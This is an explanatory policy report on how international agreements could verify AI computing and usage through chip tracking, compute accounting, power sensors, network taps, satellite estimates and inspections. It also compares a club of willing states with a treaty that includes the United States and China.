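Even that wouldn't help with small self-hosted systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four colleagues, covers only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. This threshold is meant to keep inspectors away from small users, and a firm with one eight-chip server falls far below it.

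An agreement could at least reduce the number of large sites that nobody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public research had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Because so few companies make advanced chips, governments could track every new chip from the factory to its data center. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. They also found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring declared sites than on finding undeclared ones.

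### What the verification designs could show

Most plans for verifying AI agreements aim to prevent dangerous AI development, not to produce statistics, but some of their methods could also measure AI use.

Baker and colleagues divide the work into two tasks: checking that declared computing is what the operator says it is, and checking that nobody is doing a lot of undeclared computing. They propose six layers of evidence that are largely independent, so one can catch what another misses. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three use security features inside AI chips, taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The plan uses satellite images only as a supplement.

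*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains why a government would need such methods. Satellites and intelligence can reveal roughly what computing and power infrastructure another country has, but they can't reliably show what its data centers compute. They are mainly useful for making incomplete or false declarations riskier.

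The methods differ in how soon governments could use them:

| Method | What it could show about AI use | New hardware | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether a company uses an undisclosed model, and what for | None | Now |
| Inspections | How many chips a site holds, and of which type | None | Now, if the country lets inspectors in |
| Power or current sensors | Whether chips are doing the kind of work the operator declared | Sensors and tamper-proof enclosures | Several months at the earliest |
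| Network taps | Which model answered a sample of requests | Taps, and a secure data center for checking the records | Several months to two years, plus installation |
| New features inside chips | Which programs and models a chip ran | New chips | Several years |

The dates in the table are guesses, and some are optimistic. Harack and colleagues think companies could design, build and install devices outside the chips within "several months of focused efforts". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, allows up to two years to design and test one such device, a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart expect most other technical methods to need years of research. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, experts' estimates for verification hardware that rival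 states could rely on varied even more widely, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Harack and colleagues also thought governments could already verify agreements to share knowledge or chips, within political limits. They thought governments could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

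Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it, is the most useful of these methods for measuring AI use. The operator keeps a register of what its chips do, and an inspector checks it. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its register might list 2.2 million chip-hours spent answering users' requests, 3.5 million on training and research, and 1.5 million idle.

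An inspector who has counted the chips can check that the logged hours are consistent with that count. The inspector can then pick entries at random, rerun the work and compare the results. If 1% of the entries were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false entry about 95% of the time.

In this example, about 30% of the chip-hours served users. Satellite images can't show that share, which greatly affects estimates of the capacity serving users. At Huawei's Horinger campus, outside evidence and rough assumptions put that capacity between 2,000 and 68,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei declared a share of 30% and inspectors confirmed it, the range would shrink to between 11,000 and 42,000, even if satellites remained the only evidence of the campus's size.

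Running the work again could expose a company's model and its users' prompts, so the designs try to keep both from the inspector. Harack and colleagues describe how this could work:

1. As the chips work, the operator produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can read the data from the code, but any later change to the data would produce a different code.
2. The operator takes the selected records to a neutral data center, which both countries have built and guard together.
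3. Software there checks the records against the commitments and runs the agreed tests.
4. Only the result leaves the building, for example that the records match.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the same idea to data from network taps. Its design could distinguish inference from training, and check which models a site runs and whether people use them for permitted purposes.

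A statistical office would gain little from that last ability, because it could ask hosts for token totals by customer industry instead of having software process people's prompts.

The designs also close only part of the internal-use gap. A chip does the same work whether a request comes from a customer or an employee, so inspectors couldn't distinguish the two using sensors or repeated calculations. They would also need the company's account records or interviews with its staff.

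Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor all inference with a given model, because that requires knowing where every copy is. They suggest using strong security to keep the model's parameters inside one data center and monitoring that site closely. This could work for a secret model inside a company, but not for an open-weight model, which anyone can already download.

### What researchers tested in 2026

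Researchers have tested some of these methods in small trials. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current that an AI chip drew over 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or doing inference. Kimpson then trained a detection model only on data from the two permitted activities, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything else. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. During continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

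This is encouraging, because Scher and Thiergart had thought that classifying a chip's work from its power use would probably be difficult if a state was trying to mislead inspectors. But a large site would need a much lower rate of false alarms. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor that gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. That rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only one false alarm. The monitor also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work, which inspectors would have to supervise.

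Two companies are testing equipment on racks of servers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the engineering firm's own pilot, which uses network taps and repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which should make its results more reliable than a developer's own account. Both trials are far smaller than a data center with tens of thousands of chips.

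Another approach uses mathematical proofs instead of inspectors. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular response. A hospital could use such a proof to check that its supplier hadn't substituted a cheaper model. Usage statistics are harder to verify this way, because a proof of one response doesn't show how many others the host produced.

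*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that passes between a cluster of chips and the outside world. The records would provide raw evidence of what the cluster did, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. Other checks would still be needed to establish whether the records match the operator's declaration.

Some simpler checks could begin sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) identifies ten that the United States could introduce within about a year, and suggests that they could later support international agreements. It rates on-site inspections as highly effective but costly and invasive, and gives the same effectiveness rating to a check that measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers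 per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 400 kilometers of the server. This check can confirm which country a chip is in, but not who is renting it from abroad.

An audit of how much computing capacity a cloud company supplies to each customer is the check that comes closest to usage data. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as moderately effective and relatively invasive, based on judgment rather than measured detection rates. They also note that some foreign data centers with special US approval already have to keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year, so site declarations wouldn't be entirely new.

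None of this is enough to enforce a strict treaty yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on AI training today would probably require countries to shut data centers down, with inspectors and satellites verifying the shutdown. With better verification tools, the data centers could reopen.

Countries can verify statistics on AI use less strictly than a ban on dangerous models, because false statistics do less harm. A country that secretly trained a dangerous model could gain a military advantage, while one that overstated its hospitals' token use would mostly mislead economists. A labor ministry wants totals, such as the share of computing that goes to training. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that these totals reveal little about whether a country is following rules on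 AI development. That is a good argument against relying on them to enforce a treaty, but they would still be useful as statistics.

### When a declaration and an estimate disagree

Governments could immediately start checking a data center's declared power against a satellite estimate, but they would need to know how large a difference should worry them.

Suppose a country declares that a site has 100 MW of IT power, and a foreign analyst estimates 150 MW from its cooling equipment. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the real figure. Because this error is a ratio, the calculation uses natural logarithms. If the logarithms of the errors follow a normal distribution, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of zero, so:

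standard deviation = ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 = 0.26

difference = ln (150 ÷ 100) = 0.41, or about 1.5 standard deviations

Even if the declaration is true, an estimate will come out this high or higher about 6% of the time. Among 100 honestly declared sites, this would happen at about six, so a government that looked only for the worst mismatches would nearly always find some.

Now suppose the analyst picks four sites in advance and finds the same 50% excess at each. If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, and the standard deviation of their average is half as large:

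standard deviation of the average = 0.26 ÷ √4 = 0.13

The excess is now about 3.1 standard deviations. Honest declarations would produce an average excess that large only about once in a thousand times.

How suspicious the government should be also depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose it initially thought there was a 5% chance that the country was declaring only two-thirds of its real capacity at every site, and a 95% chance that the country was honest. The evidence from one site would raise the 5% to about 15%, and the evidence from four independent sites would raise it to about 86%.

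If all four estimates shared the same error, together they would be no stronger than a single estimate, at 1.5 standard deviations. For example, the analyst's model might overestimate the capacity of a cooling unit that the sites use, or the operator might always install 50% more cooling than its computers need.

Real errors are probably partly shared. If *r* is the share of the variance that all the sites have in common and *n* is the number of sites:

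standard deviation of the average = 0.26 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If the sites share half their variance, the four together give about 2.0 standard deviations instead of 3.1, and even a thousand sites would give no more than 2.2.

A single inspection could solve this problem, but more satellite images of the same kind can't. If inspectors examine the servers and power supply at one of the four sites and confirm 100 MW, the analyst's model is probably wrong for that kind of equipment, and the other three mismatches become much weaker evidence of false declarations. If the inspectors find 150 MW, the government has good reason to doubt the other three declarations. An agreement that allowed only a few visits a year could therefore improve the estimates for many sites.

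Clear definitions matter here too. A site with 100 MW of IT power may draw 140 MW in total. If the country had declared IT power and the analyst had estimated total power, the figures to compare would be 140 and 150 MW, and that difference is well within the normal error.

### Would declarations expose secrets?

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data center's location or capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. A country that declares both its total computing capacity and the amount that serves users also reveals, by subtraction, how much is left for training, research and military work.

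A government can reduce this risk by asking for less information. Partners could exchange token totals without listing any sites, or share a site list confidentially. A list might reveal little new about the largest sites, since Epoch AI already publishes the locations and estimated capacity of many of them. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centers away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that future inspectors don't see more than they need to.

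Software can also protect secrets better than a human inspector, who may remember everything they see. As Lawfare explains, programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the check requires, and both sides can read the code before it runs. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how such mutual inspection could work.

However, the UN board doubts that today's secure computing features could withstand every state's attempts to break them, and Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power. The reply to the secrecy objection is therefore convincing for exchanging statistics but much less so for inspecting a company's most advanced internal model.

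### Would good outside data make an agreement unnecessary?

Even perfect satellite estimates of the size of a rival's data centers wouldn't show who uses the chips or how much of the computing serves users, so a government with them may still have reason to negotiate.

Outside data and declarations also make each other more useful. A country could leave a large campus off its list with little fear of being caught if no one had satellite images to check the list against. Without a list, an analyst who finds an unfamiliar campus can't tell whether the country is hiding it or never had a reason to mention it.

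Close observation could also push countries to hide more, especially if a government uses its estimates to decide which chip exports to block. Wasil and colleagues suggest that commitments to non-interference and data exchange, like those in the START treaty, could help. If the rules of the earlier nuclear agreements applied, for example, China could keep enclosing its substations but couldn't start covering its cooling equipment to block the view.

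No such promise protects AI monitoring today, so a government monitoring from outside has to accept the risk of concealment. It can limit that risk by using the data only for the purpose it has announced, because companies and countries have less reason to hide from a statistical exchange than from a search for sanctions targets.

### A club of willing states or a treaty with the United States and China

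The objection that rivals won't join is partly right. The United States and China have taken some small steps. In September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). As reported, none of these steps includes exchanging usage data or inspecting data centers.

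Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that disputes over access and verification will make US-China talks fragile. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes a more modest start, with the two countries sharing information about emerging threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that both countries could check.

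Other governments don't have to wait. Those that signed the September call for incident reports, for instance, could form a club to exchange AI statistics. It would fill different gaps from a treaty that included the two largest AI powers:

| | Club of willing states | Treaty that includes the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Use by members' residents and businesses | Good coverage, if hosts that want their custom comply | Better coverage, because the hosts' own governments could order them to report |
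| Computing capacity | Mostly smaller sites on members' territory | Most of the world's capacity |
| Models used only inside companies | Few of the most advanced ones | Most of the advanced ones, if the treaty allows inspections |
| Self-hosted open-weight models | Comparable business surveys | The same surveys, plus better records of large chip purchases |
| Main way of checking | Comparing hosts' totals with customers' | Satellites and inspectors, with sensors later |
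| Main obstacle | Companies' reluctance, and pressure from governments outside the club | Distrust between rivals, and technology that isn't ready |

An agreement between rivals would probably need different inspectors from a club that only exchanges statistics. Uppsala University (2026) distinguishes three models from past treaties: states inspect each other, create a new organization or use an existing one. Mutual inspection has been the most common, and rivals might insist on it. A club could ask an existing body such as the OECD to compare its members' figures, which would avoid the cost of creating a new one.

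A club may also face competition. Nemko Digital's *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai in July to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which also aims to set international standards. If the two groups counted tokens differently, nobody could compare their totals. They could agree on a definition even if they refused to exchange any data.

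A club would probably be enough for a health ministry that wants to know how much its hospitals rely on foreign AI. The ministry could obtain totals from a handful of hosts and check them against the hospitals' invoices. A defense ministry that wants to know what a rival's laboratories do with their chips would learn little from the club. Until the rival accepts inspections, the defense ministry will have to rely on satellites, chip records and intelligence.
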